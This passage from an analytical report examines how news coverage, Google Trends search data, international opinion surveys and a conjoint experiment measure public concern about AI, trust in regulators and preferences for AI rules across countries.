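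Paywalls affect the studies unequally. Allaham and colleagues could download only 17.5 percent of the links in the six-country study and 26.2 percent in the 27-country study. If subscription newspapers write more about investment and competition than free ones do, both samples understate how much coverage those subjects get. Piper and Pearman avoided much of the problem by using Factiva, a commercial archive. Their largest North American source was the Wall Street Journal, which charges for access. But they covered only 12 outlets, while the harm articles in the 27-country study came from 157.

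In the 27-country study, right-leaning outlets in Oceania mentioned existential risk in 23.1 percent of their articles and societal risk in 61.5 percent. These percentages could come from as few as 13 articles, with three mentioning existential risk and eight mentioning societal risk. Allaham and colleagues say that such outlets were only marginally present in their Oceania sample, so these figures should not count as evidence about Australian or New Zealand conservatives.

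All three studies also relied on GPT-4o to sort articles, so they could share its mistakes. Piper and Pearman used Gemini as well, and the odds that GPT-4o found a cautionary moral were about half of Gemini's on the same articles. That difference was nearly as large as the one between North American and Chinese coverage before the adjustment for sentiment. The regional comparison is still fair because both models read every article, but the overall percentage of "cautionary" articles depends heavily on the model.

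The main data are also two years old. The articles Piper and Pearman studied end in September 2024, and those the Allaham team studied end in October. A study by the media analysis company Carma covered 12,000 articles from 37 markets in 2025. Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* reports that 57 percent of this coverage was positive, with more caution in Europe and more discussion of development in the Middle East and North Africa. Chief executives were the most visible commentators and the most consistently positive, which again suggests that tone depends partly on whom journalists quote.

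None of these studies covers the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 or the public argument about who was to blame. Piper and Pearman expect each region's usual tone to keep its AI stories fairly stable over time. Coverage of the break-in would be a good test of this, since newspapers in every region had the same event to report.

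## What search data can and cannot show about public attention

News archives show what people could have read about AI, but records of internet searches are better evidence of what they chose to look up. Google publishes search statistics through Google Trends, a free website that charts interest in a search term by country and date. Calculating a country's attention ratio this way takes only minutes, but the result is easy to misread. There appears to be no sound published comparison of searches for AI risk and AI regulation across countries.

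### From searches to a score

Google Trends does not show how many people searched for a term. According to Google's FAQ, the company takes a sample of searches and divides the searches for a term by all searches in the same place and period. Without this step, the places with the most searches would always rank highest. Google then rescales the results so that the highest point in the request is 100, and rounds them to whole numbers. Before rounding, a term's score in a given week is:

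$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{n/N}{M}$$

Here n is the number of sampled searches for the term that week, N is the total number of sampled searches that week, and M is the highest n/N for any term in the request in any week.

In an invented example, a researcher requests "AI risk" and "AI regulation" together, once for country A and once for country B. In the week of interest, A scores 40 for risk and 20 for regulation, while B scores 10 for both. The attention ratio, risk divided by regulation, is 2 in A and 1 in B. These ratios are comparable because N and M are the same for both terms within each request, so they cancel out and each ratio is the number of risk searches per regulation search.

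Scores from separate requests cannot be compared directly, because each request sets its own highest value to 100. Suppose "AI risk" scores 40 in country A and 10 in country B. In A, 100 stands for 5 in every 100,000 searches. In B, it stands for 50 in every 100,000, because a vote in parliament once caused a surge in searches for "AI regulation". "AI risk" then makes up 2 in every 100,000 searches in A and 5 in every 100,000 in B, so people in B are more interested in AI risk despite the lower score.

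The ratio is also misleading if the researcher requests the two terms separately. If "AI regulation" peaks at 25 in A's joint request, requesting it alone rescales that peak to 100 and raises its score of 20 to 80. If "AI risk" still scores 40, A's ratio falls from 2 to 0.5, even though searches in A have not changed.

### Rare terms and small samples

"AI risk" and "AI regulation" are rare searches compared with "weather" or "ChatGPT", and rounding badly distorts the scores of rare terms. A score of 40 can mean anything from 39.5 to 40.5, which is a small difference, but a score of 1 can mean anything from 0.5 to 1.5. *Calibration of Google Trends Time Series* (West, 2020) gives a formula for the resulting uncertainty in a ratio. The table applies it to the invented countries and to a country C where both terms are rare.

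| Country | "AI risk" | "AI regulation" | Ratio | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 2 | 1.93 to 2.08 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.90 to 1.11 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 to 5 |

Country C has the same ratio as A, but its true ratio could be half as high or more than twice as high. Adding a popular term to the request increases this uncertainty. If searches for "ChatGPT" peaked at a hundred times the peak for "AI risk", A's scores of 40 and 20 would both become 0. West showed the same effect with five Bavarian towns. People searched for Munich so much more than for the others that the small town of Arnstorf scored 0 throughout 2019.

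West's solution is to compare a rare term with a slightly more popular one, compare that with a more popular one still, and multiply the ratios. If searches for x are a fifth of those for y, and searches for y are a fifth of those for z, then searches for x are a twenty-fifth of those for z. West used this method to estimate that Munich was about 2 percent as popular as the search term "facebook", and Arnstorf about 0.003 percent. The method makes ratios within a country much more precise, but it doesn't make levels comparable between countries, since people in one country may search for "facebook" far more often than people in another. *Can online attention signals help fact-checkers fact-check?* (2021) used West's method in several countries and had to build a separate set of comparison terms for each.

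Sampling is another source of error. *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models* (2021) reports on repeated downloads of data for the same economic search topics in the United States and Brazil, covering 2009 to 2019. Because Google keeps drawing new samples, two samples for the same topic, place and period sometimes correlated at only 0.496. Researchers can reduce this error by averaging many downloads. Google also adds random noise to protect privacy, and warns that this can produce false spikes for rarely used terms. It shows a 0 when too few people have searched. All these problems are worse in small countries, so a ranking of countries by attention ratio will tend to have small countries at both ends, even if their people are no different from people elsewhere.

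Google (2025) announced a test version of an interface that would remove some of these obstacles by letting researchers download Trends data with a program. According to Google's application page, the interface does not rescale each request to 100, so users can combine requests and compare countries. But Google limited access to a small group of testers, and Urman, Hannák and Baumann (2026) reported in *GoogleTrendArchive* that they did not have access.

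### What people mean by a search

A precise ratio can still mislead if the search terms mean different things in the two countries. The Chinese word *anquan*, for example, can mean either "safety" or "security". Even the abbreviation "AI" changes between languages, to "KI" in German and "IA" in French and Spanish. Germans who search for "AI risk" in English are probably more likely than other Germans to be researchers or to work in technology, so a study that used English terms everywhere would probably compare the American public with a more specialized group of Germans.

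Google offers "topics", which combine searches in different languages. Its topic for Munich includes searches for "München" and "Monaco di Baviera". Topics work well for a city but are harder to trust for an abstract idea. According to the OECD's methodological note, *Google Trends Data*, the organisation had to remove Adobe Illustrator, a drawing program often shortened to "AI", when it used topics to track interest in AI.

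The name of a law can distort the ratio too. Europeans who want to know about AI rules may search for "AI Act" instead of "AI regulation". Leaving out the law's name would understate Europeans' interest in regulation, but including it would count a lot of routine compliance work as public interest. Searches for "AI risk" have a similar problem, because some come from students writing essays or people who have just seen a film about killer robots.

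Brookings' *Views of AI, robots, and automation based on internet search data*, an American study from 2018, acknowledged that searches measure interest in a topic but not whether people feel positive or negative about it. The news site Cybernews and the software company nexos.ai were less careful in 2025, when they grouped American searches into five categories of "anxiety" about AI. According to Mulcrone's *Why Is Anxiety About AI Tools Outpacing Enthusiasm?*, the searches under control and regulation included "Is AI legal". Someone who types this may be afraid of AI, or may want to use it for a job application. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) also presented the results as the concerns of "U.S. workers", although Google Trends does not show whether the people searching are workers.

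### Countries that use other search engines

Google does not offer its search engine in mainland China, so any Google Trends scores for the mainland come from a small and unusual group, such as people who get around the state's internet controls. Researchers need a domestic source instead, such as the index from Baidu, a large Chinese search company. Baidu's index is based on a weighted count of searches, whereas Google Trends uses a share of all searches.

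Researchers could in principle compare a ratio of two Baidu figures with a ratio of two Google scores, since the units cancel out. However, Baidu's users may differ from Google's, and censorship affects what Chinese people see and perhaps what they dare to look up. A low figure for searches about AI regulation could mean that people have no interest in it or that they see no point in searching. South Korea and Russia also have large search engines of their own. Google Trends also does not count questions people ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, which could make interest in AI seem to fall fastest in the countries that use AI most.

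### The jump in the summer of 2025

Google Trends scores for "AI risk" and "AI safety" rose sharply on 5 June 2025. They stayed high until 1 August, then dropped back the next day to their earlier pattern of steady growth.

One proposed explanation is a European Commission consultation on which AI systems should count as "high-risk" under the AI Act. Organisations preparing replies might have looked up the subject. The consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened a consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk*, so it opened a day after the jump and closed two weeks before the drop. Some respondents evidently worked up to the deadline, since CPME's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* (2025), the reply of a European doctors' organisation, is time-stamped 23:31 on the last day.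 But they had no reason to keep searching for two more weeks. The questionnaire was also aimed mainly at specialists, such as companies that supply or use high-risk systems.

Another date in the AI Act fits the end of the jump better. The scores fell on 2 August 2025, the day duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply. Companies may have searched less once the deadline had passed, but compliance work does not usually stop the day a law takes effect, and the deadline does not explain why the jump started suddenly.

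American politics may account for part of the rise. In the Cybernews study, searches about control and regulation rose by 256 percent between the weeks of 25 May and 22 June. PropertyCasualty360 reports a 325 percent rise in searches about privacy. The study linked the increase to a dispute over whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI, and to a new AI law in Texas. These events were unrelated to the Commission's questionnaire, but they unfolded over several weeks, so they do not explain why scores for "AI risk" changed abruptly on two days.

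A fault in the data would explain the abruptness more easily. Google says that automated searches occasionally remain in Trends, and a program that ran only from June to August would leave this pattern. Google may also have changed how it samples searches. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025) reports that such a change in January 2022 raised search volumes compared with earlier data. TickerTrends' *Correcting the Signal* describes another apparent fault in mid-October 2025, when unrelated search terms all jumped at once. TickerTrends sells corrected search data, so it has an interest in finding faults, but unrelated terms do not normally rise together. Cybernews found that searches about job losses rose by 233 percent in the week of 19 October and attributed this to job cuts at Amazon, but some of the increase may have come from the same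 fault.

The cause of the summer jump is still unknown. Researchers could check whether unrelated terms jumped on the same days, which would indicate a fault at Google, and whether the rise was concentrated in EU countries, which would support the consultation theory. If a fault raised "AI risk" and "AI regulation" by the same factor, the attention ratio would not change. If it doubled only "AI risk" for those 58 days, it would raise both that term's 2025 average and the ratio for the year by about 16 percent, assuming level interest otherwise. The American surge in regulation searches would lower the ratio. Those searches rose by 256 percent, to 3.56 times their earlier level, so with no change in searches for risk, the ratio would fall by 72 percent in four weeks. A ratio based on one month may therefore depend mostly on what the legislature was debating at the time.

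### Checks against surveys

Search data would be better evidence of public attention if searches rose and fell with survey answers. Rafe and Das (2026) checked this for AI in *Coupled-NeuralHP*. They combined monthly American scores for 20 search terms, including "machine learning", "ChatGPT" and "AI regulation", into a single index for 2014 to 2023 and compared it with the share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that they had heard a lot about AI. The correlation was 0.57.

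Rafe and Das had Pew data for only three points in time, far too few to establish a correlation between searches and awareness. If the two were unrelated, three random points would produce a correlation of 0.57 or higher about 31 percent of the time. With three points, the correlation would have to be about 0.997 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Rafe and Das present the comparison as descriptive and do not use the survey data in their model.

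Even a much stronger correlation would not have validated the attention ratio. The index measures interest in AI in general and does not include "AI risk". Its terms were also collected separately, so it does not show which terms were more popular.

A 2025 Pew survey of about 5,000 Americans only partly matches the Cybernews search data, though Mulcrone thought the two agreed. When people who rated AI's risks to society as high explained why, their most common concern was that AI would weaken human skills and relationships. None of the five Cybernews categories covered this, so the search study could not have found it. A search study only covers the terms researchers thought to include, so it can miss unexpected concerns that open survey questions can reveal.

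### Published comparisons between countries

The closest thing to a proper international comparison, *Global Interest in Artificial Intelligence* (Santonen and Kaivo-oja, 2024), covers interest in the technology, not its dangers. It compared searches for 17 AI technologies and found interest in 80 countries and regions. Interest correlated only weakly with national income, and Ethiopia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Nepal scored higher than many richer places. People in these countries may be keen on AI, or the scores may reflect who is online. Google measures searches for a topic as a share of all searches, and where fewer people are online, students and technical workers may make up more of the users. Brookings found a similarly odd result within the United States, where Monroe, Louisiana, showed more than twice as much interest in AI as San Francisco.

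The OECD's *Google search terms can say a lot* also covers technologies such as intelligent transport in Italy and language processing in South Korea. According to its methodological note, comparisons between countries "are not valid" for one of its charts, because it scales each country's figures to that country's own peak.

The Washington Examiner's *Study* (2023) reported that the United States came first in a website's purported ranking of countries by fear of AI. The website counted searches in Google Keyword Planner, a tool for advertisers. The search phrases included "how AI" and "can AI", which could begin almost any question, and they were in English, which favors English-speaking countries. The Independent published a British study of AI worries that used the same tool, but its monthly search volumes cannot be compared with the relative scores in the American Cybernews study.

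Urman and colleagues built an archive that researchers can use without choosing search terms in advance. They saved Google's lists of suddenly popular searches in 125 countries from November 2024 to January 2026, recording 7.6 million surges. Researchers could look through these for AI stories that drew attention in many countries at once. However, the archive leaves out steady, low-level interest, and Urman and colleagues caution that differences between countries may come from population, internet use or Google's thresholds.

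To study the attention ratio soundly, researchers would need to request data on AI risk and AI regulation together for each country, over several years, and download the data more than once. Native speakers would need to draw up the lists of search terms, including the names of local laws. The researchers should then recalculate every ratio, leaving out one term at a time, because a gap between Germany and the United States that disappears without the words "AI Act" would be weak evidence of how worried Germans are.

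## What surveys show about concern, trust and support for regulation

Surveys measure how people feel about AI, which search records do not show. Pollsters have asked people in dozens of countries how much AI worries them, whom they trust to regulate it and, less often, what they want the rules to protect. The answers to these questions differ a good deal, though people often treat them as one question.

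### Opposite headlines in one week

The Pew Research Center surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026 and published the results on 17 September in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert et al., 2026). In the median country, 37 percent of people were more concerned than excited about AI and 41 percent were equally concerned and excited, according to *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026). Five days later, the polling company Gallup published its own survey of 37 countries in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), which reported that optimism outweighed concern. More adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of Gallup's 37 countries, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026).

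The main cause is probably the wording. Pew asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both, so each person can give only one answer (Pew Research Center 2026, American questionnaire). Gallup tested a similar either/or question, "more hopeful or more worried", on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, and decided against it. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe an Indian woman who said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried", and a South African businessman who felt pride, unease and fear about the same technology. Gallup's final questionnaire has separate yes/no questions about feelings such as happiness, sadness and worry.

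Asking about good and bad feelings separately does not by itself make a result more positive, because a person who reports both counts on both sides. The result becomes more positive if people in Pew's large middle group report good feelings more often than bad ones, or if people Pew labels "more concerned" also report good feelings. The table shows how this could happen among 100 people. The first two group sizes are Pew's 2026 medians, and the other numbers are invented.

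| Answer to Pew's question | People | Report a positive feeling | Report a negative feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37 | 15 | 37 |
| Equally both | 41 | 38 | 28 |
| More excited than concerned | 17 | 17 | 3 |
| No answer | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 68 |

In Pew's survey, concern about AI leads excitement by 37% to 17%. In Gallup's, positive feelings lead negative ones by 70% to 68%. The results differ because the surveys asked different questions, not because people changed their minds.

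Gallup also skips its questions about attitudes for people who have never heard of AI, while Pew's percentages include them. The difference matters most in poorer countries. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), which reports an earlier Pew survey of 25 countries, found that 49 percent of Kenyans had heard or read nothing about AI. Yet 91 percent chose one of the three answers about concern and excitement, so at least 40 percent of Kenyans said how they felt about AI without having heard of it before the interview. In many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were also more likely to be mainly excited, so leaving out people who have never heard of it should make Gallup's results more positive.

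The choice of countries explains less of the difference. Both surveys covered 37 countries, but not necessarily the same ones. In Pew's 2025 data, the median share of people who were mainly concerned was 36 percent across the 16 high-income countries and 31 percent across the nine middle-income ones, and concerned people outnumbered excited ones in all nine. With more middle-income countries, Pew would have found less concern, but still more concern than excitement.

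Both companies find that people in Western countries worry a lot. Pew's question about jobs shows the gap between rich and poor countries most clearly. According to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026), 76 percent of South Koreans and Australians and 71 percent of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in their country over the next 20 years. The median across countries was 46 percent, while 9 percent expected more jobs, 13 percent expected little difference and 25 percent were unsure. Nigeria was the only country where more people expected gains (27 percent) than losses (26 percent).

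Pew researcher Moira Fagan linked the gap to how much people hear about AI. People in wealthy countries hear more, and those who hear more tend to expect job losses. A simpler reason may be that people in poorer countries are less sure what to expect. Within many middle-income countries, poorer and less educated people were less likely to predict job losses, and TechSpot attributes much of this to "not sure" answers.

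### Excited and nervous people

Ipsos, another polling company, asks people whether they agree with separate statements about AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics, gives the results of the 2025 survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries. About 53 percent agreed that AI products made them excited and 52 percent agreed that AI products made them nervous, so some people must have agreed with both. People in North America and Europe were generally more nervous and less excited. Excitement was highest in China and Indonesia, where fewer than half were nervous. In India, nervousness rose by 14 percentage points in a year and excitement rose by two.

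A second Ipsos survey, commissioned by Google, shows how much results can vary with the question and the sample. Ipsos (2026) surveyed about 21,000 adults online in 21 countries in September and October 2025. Google reports that 69 percent of people in India and Mexico were excited about AI, compared with 33 percent of Americans. Earlier in 2025, Pew found that 16 percent of people in India, 13 percent in Mexico and 10 percent in the United States were more excited than concerned.

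The option to answer "equally" explains much of this difference, but probably not all of it. In Mexico, 47 percent of Pew's respondents chose that answer. If Pew had removed it and all of them had chosen excitement instead, the excited share would have been 60 percent, still below 69 percent. Differences between the samples may explain the rest. Pew interviewed Mexicans face to face, while Ipsos reached only those online. Pew also found that people who use the internet almost constantly are more excited about AI than others.

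Public First, a London consultancy, polled 18,000 people in 15 countries in 2026, and more than 90 percent thought that AI would transform the world (Chen, 2026, *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*). The most common fears included losing jobs, losing human control over advanced systems and misuse by criminals or other bad actors, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. Job loss belongs to the regulatory frame and the other two fears fit the technical-security frame better, so the public does not seem to have chosen between the two frames.

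National averages can also hide disagreement within a country. In Pew's 2025 survey, 47 percent of Greeks and 50 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. But among adults under 35, the share was only 18 percent in Greece, compared with 47 percent in the United States. Most of the Greek concern came from older people, 59 percent of whom were more concerned than excited. Anyone who attributes Greek concern to a shared national culture would have to explain why it is so much less common among young Greeks.

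### Which powers people trust to regulate AI

In 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53 percent trusted the EU, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China. A year later, the order reversed in seven middle-income countries, where The News International reports medians of 43 percent for China, 35 percent for the United States and 34 percent for the EU.

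In Pew's 2025 data, median trust in China was already higher among middle-income countries than among rich ones, so these numbers do not mean that trust in China rose by 16 points in a year.

| Countries | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, all 25 | 53% | 37% | 27% |
| 2025, 16 high-income | 54% | 36% | 22% |
| 2025, nine middle-income | 42% | 50% | 39% |
| 2026, seven middle-income | 34% | 35% | 43% |

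China's median is only four points higher than in the middle-income countries Pew surveyed in 2025, while the American median is 15 points lower and the EU's is eight points lower. Even this comparison is unreliable, because the two surveys covered different countries. Pew's 2025 survey did not include Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, or the West Bank and East Jerusalem, which The News International lists as places where people trusted China most. Fagan said that favourable views of China had risen in many middle-income countries over the past year, so part of the change may be real. Pew would need to compare answers from the same countries in both years to find out.

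Some reports of the survey made the result sound broader. CGTN, China's state broadcaster, reported in *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026) that China is more trusted "among 12 countries and regions", and its summary does not mention income. Public First's poll, published three months earlier, was less favorable to China. Constantin (2026), in *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, reported that most people saw China as ahead of the United States in AI capability but that China trailed on trust.

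Trust in each power to regulate AI also depends heavily on what people think of that power in general. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* found that in Turkey, 57 percent of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12 percent of those with an unfavourable view. In Germany, 43 percent of people who liked the right-wing populist party Alternative for Germany trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78 percent of those who did not. That 35-point gap is larger than the 33-point gap between Germany (71 percent) and Greece (38 percent), the most and least trusting EU countries in the survey.

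### Trust in one's own government

People tend to trust their own country to regulate AI more than they trust foreign powers to do so, but two surveys from the spring of 2025 differ on where trust in one's own country is high. Pew asked whether people trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, while Ipsos asked whether they trusted their government to regulate it responsibly. The AI Index reports that trust in the Ipsos survey ranged from 31 percent in the United States to 81 percent in Singapore.

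| | Pew: trust own country | Ipsos: trust own government |
|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 65% |
| Indonesia | 74% | 76% |
| Germany | 70% | 49% |
| Canada | 64% | 40% |
| South Korea | 55% | 46% |
| United States | 44% | 31% |
| Argentina | 33% | 61% |

Across the 21 countries that both surveys covered, the correlation between their results is only 0.32. Argentina, for example, is near the bottom in one survey and well above average in the other. Stanford HAI describes the United States as having the lowest trust of any country surveyed, but five countries, including Japan and Italy, were lower in Pew's survey.

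The wording could explain some of the gap between Pew's and Ipsos's figures. An American who dislikes the president may still trust "the U.S." because of its courts, its states or its next government. This would make Pew's figures higher, as they are in most rich countries. It cannot explain Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Italy or Poland, where Ipsos found at least eight points more trust than Pew. In Latin America, people who answer online surveys may be richer and more optimistic than average. A ranking of countries by trust from a single survey is therefore weak evidence, particularly for countries in the middle.

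### What people want rules to protect

The level of trust in a country does not show whether people want more regulation. Trust is fairly low in the United States, but in a 2025 survey by the Civic Health and Institutions Project, an American research group, 41 percent expected federal regulation of AI not to go far enough and 27 percent expected it to go too far, according to the AI Index. More people worried about too little regulation than too much in every state. About a third were unsure, and there was little difference between the parties.

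Disclosure rules are popular nearly everywhere. In the Ipsos survey of 30 countries, 79 percent of respondents agreed that companies should have to say when a product uses AI. Such a rule is easy to support, though, because respondents weren't asked to consider any drawbacks.

Ipsos's survey for Google asked people which mattered more to them: advances in science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation, or protection through regulation for industries that AI may affect. Overall, 58 percent chose innovation and 41 percent chose protection.

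| | Innovation | Protection through regulation |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 70% | 30% |
| Poland | 67% | 33% |
| France | 65% | 35% |
| Germany | 63% | 37% |
| United States | 53% | 44% |
| Italy | 52% | 48% |
| Ireland | 48% | 52% |
| India | 46% | 54% |

Regulation had a smaller share of support in France and Germany than in the United States, and the largest share in India. These results count against the ideas that Europeans are the most attached to regulation and that people in poorer countries put growth first. However, the question was about protecting *industries*, and the alternative, "science, medicine", is attractive to anyone. A German who wants strict rules to protect patients or job applicants may not want to shield industry from competition. Support for protection also varied among the seven EU countries surveyed, from 33 percent in Poland to 52 percent in Ireland, even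 though all seven are under the AI Act.

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, found that when people chose among broad values, human rights came first in every country surveyed and national security ranked lower. This supports the regulatory frame over the national-security frame, but it shows only what people value. Someone who cares most about patients' rights may still think hiring better security engineers is the best way to protect a hospital.

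### Whether worried publics have strong rules

The table compares the levels of concern and trust that Pew's 2025 survey found in six countries with each country's AI law, to test the common assumption that governments regulate AI strictly where voters fear it.

| | More concerned than excited | Trust own country to regulate | General AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 44% | No federal law |
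| Italy | 50% | 37% | EU AI Act |
| Greece | 47% | 22% | EU AI Act |
| Germany | 29% | 70% | EU AI Act |
| Japan | 28% | 41% | A 2025 law to promote AI, without penalties |
| South Korea | 16% | 55% | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 |

Countries with more public concern about AI do not always regulate it more strictly. The United States tied for the highest concern among the 25 countries Pew surveyed, but has no general federal AI law. South Korea had the least concern, but its parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, just before Pew began its interviews. The act requires companies to label AI-generated content and manage the risks of "high-impact" systems, such as those used in healthcare and hiring. It is binding but milder than the EU's law, with fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), and it also aims to promote the industry. Public fear does not seem to have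 produced it. China also has strict rules despite relatively low public nervousness about AI.

The nine EU countries in the survey share the same AI law, but the proportion of people who were mainly concerned ranged from 29 percent in Germany to 50 percent in Italy. The median for the nine was 35 percent, compared with about 32 percent for the 16 countries outside the EU. That difference is too small to mean much given how widely concern varies within the EU.

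Concern is more closely related to trust. Across all 25 countries, the correlation between the share of people who were mainly concerned and the share who trusted their own country to regulate AI was −0.51, so trust tended to be lower where concern was higher. Without India and Greece, the two extreme cases, the correlation is −0.35. Australia is an exception, with 49 percent concerned and 65 percent trusting, and so is Japan, where both concern and trust were low.

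The same relationship appears among individuals. In 19 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned. In South Korea, 66 percent of the excited group and 40 percent of the concerned group had this trust. People may worry less because they trust the authorities, as one of the Chinese experts whom Richter and colleagues interviewed suggested. Optimistic people may also just answer both questions positively. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

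Differences in concern do not explain the national differences in trust, though. Among people who were mainly concerned about AI, 56 percent of Germans trusted their country to regulate it, but only 16 percent of Greeks did. Both countries have the same EU law, so the gap probably has more to do with people's experience of government in general than with AI.

Few South Koreans were mainly concerned, but 61 percent were equally concerned and excited, the highest share in the survey. Together, the two groups made up 77 percent of South Koreans, a higher share than in India (58 percent) or Israel (55 percent) and level with Spain. By 2026, South Korea was also tied for the highest share of people expecting job losses. According to a summary of Pew's results by the Russian news agency APN, 54 percent of South Koreans expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor, more than in any other country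 it listed.

But Stanford HAI lists South Korea among the countries where more than 60 percent of people expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. The chart meant to support this claim shows the question about innovation and regulation instead, so readers cannot check the figure. If the figure is correct, South Korean opinion either changed very fast or depends heavily on the question asked.

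### Who answers, and how they answer

Even a perfectly random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The one-point difference between France and the Netherlands on Pew's measure of concern is therefore too small to show that the two countries differ. Who takes part and how they use the answer options can cause larger errors.

Online surveys miss offline people, who tend to be more worried about AI. In Greece, 20 percent of near-constant internet users were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52 percent of people who were online less often. A sample made up mostly of constant users would make Greece look like one of the least worried countries in Europe. The bias should be worst in countries where the fewest people are online. In a 47-country survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, Nigerian respondents were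 disproportionately urban and well educated, according to Stanford HAI. The researchers said that differences between countries remained after they controlled for age and education. Those controls reduce the bias but may not remove it, because online and offline people of the same age and education may still have different views of AI.

Pew avoids most of this problem by interviewing people by telephone or face to face in most countries. It used online panels in Australia and, together with some telephone interviews, in the United States. People sometimes answer more frankly online than to an interviewer, but this is unlikely to be the main reason concern was high in those two countries. Levels were almost identical in Italy, where Pew interviewed by telephone, and in Brazil, where it interviewed face to face.

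People in different cultures also tend to use answer scales differently. Researchers have often found that East Asians pick middle answers more than Americans do. Pew's 2025 results fit this, since South Korea and Japan had the largest shares choosing "equally". Some of the apparent calm in the two countries may therefore reflect a habit of avoiding extremes. But the German share was nearly as high as the Japanese one, so the answer can also express a real balance of hopes and fears.

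Some respondents also tend to agree with whatever the interviewer proposes. This affects Ipsos's statements and Gallup's yes/no questions more than Pew's choice between three feelings. In its AI survey, Ipsos (2026) found that at least two in three people in every country thought AI's benefits outweighed its environmental harm. Agreement was even higher in some of the countries most worried about environmental collapse, such as Indonesia, Thailand, South Africa and Colombia. People there may think AI's benefits justify the harm, or they may agree more readily with both the statement about AI and the one about environmental collapse. Researchers can check by asking half of the respondents whether AI's benefits outweigh its harm and the other half whether the harm outweighs the benefits. If most people in both halves agree, the answers are unreliable.

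### Questions that people cannot answer freely

Most of these surveys provide little evidence about public opinion in China, the hardest case for the usual picture of three models. In its 2025 survey, Pew asked people in 25 other countries about China but did not survey people in China. The AI Index has Ipsos data on how excited and nervous people in China feel, but its chart of trust in governments omits China. Chinese respondents asked about trust in government might also hesitate to criticise the state to a stranger. The same caution could raise trust figures in other countries where criticism is risky.

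A list experiment can reduce this problem. Researchers show half of the respondents three harmless statements and the other half the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I trust the government to regulate AI". They ask only how many statements each person agrees with, so nobody has to reveal which ones. If the first group agrees with 1.6 statements on average and the second with 2.2, about 60 percent of people agree with the sensitive one. If 85 percent say they trust the government when asked directly, the 25-point difference suggests that many people are hiding their views. The method needs large samples because its estimates are much less precise than those from direct questions.

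Questions about being "nervous" or "excited" avoid the ambiguity of *anquan*, but respondents may still be thinking of different technologies. When Gallup asked its 48 test participants what AI meant to them, they mostly described chatbots, and some South Africans used "ChatGPT" as a name for AI in general. An abstract definition confused people, so Gallup now names common uses and the tools best known in each country. Someone who thinks of a chatbot that helps with homework will probably be less worried than someone who thinks of an autonomous weapon.

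The biggest gap is that few international surveys ask people to choose between a security response and a regulatory one, so the results do not show directly which frame a public prefers. A useful question would describe an AI-assisted attack on a hospital and ask whether the government should first pay for better cyber defences, pursue the attackers abroad, or make the company that supplied the model test its product and compensate patients. Pollsters could ask this in Germany, South Korea and the United States without using the words "safety", "security" or "regulation". Conjoint experiments, one of which covered seven countries, come closer to offering this kind of choice.

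## What experiments show about the rules people prefer

Most survey questions about AI let people support every proposal at once. A conjoint experiment makes them choose between invented proposals, so researchers can measure how much each feature of a proposal matters. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports one with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is the best evidence so far on which kinds of AI rules people in different countries prefer.

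### Pairs of invented proposals

The survey company Dynata recruited at least 2,000 people in each country from online panels in December 2025. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals and chose one from each pair. Three pairs dealt with AI in the workplace, three with policing and three with warfare. Before each set of three, participants read a short text on the benefits and risks, such as higher productivity and lost jobs. The proposals varied in three ways:

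- **Aim:** to strengthen people's safety against AI harms, or to strengthen technological innovation in AI
- **Who develops the rules:** government authorities, or technology firms
- **Level:** national, or international

For example, a participant might choose between safety rules that governments develop internationally and innovation rules that companies develop nationally. Participants also rated each proposal from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Because a computer combined the features at random, proposals for safety came from governments no more often than proposals for innovation did. Any difference in popularity must therefore come from the difference in aim.

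The experiment does not directly compare the technical-security frame with the regulatory frame, because every proposal was a form of regulation. "Safety" could mean protection from accidents, attackers or unfair employers, so someone who chose a safety proposal may have wanted engineers to test models more thoroughly or courts to compensate victims.

### What a 12-point gap means

Participants chose about 56 percent of the proposals that aimed at safety and 44 percent of those that aimed at innovation, a gap of 12.5 percentage points. These percentages are marginal means, which average over the proposals' other features. Participants preferred government rules to company rules by only 2.9 points, and international rules to national ones by the same margin.

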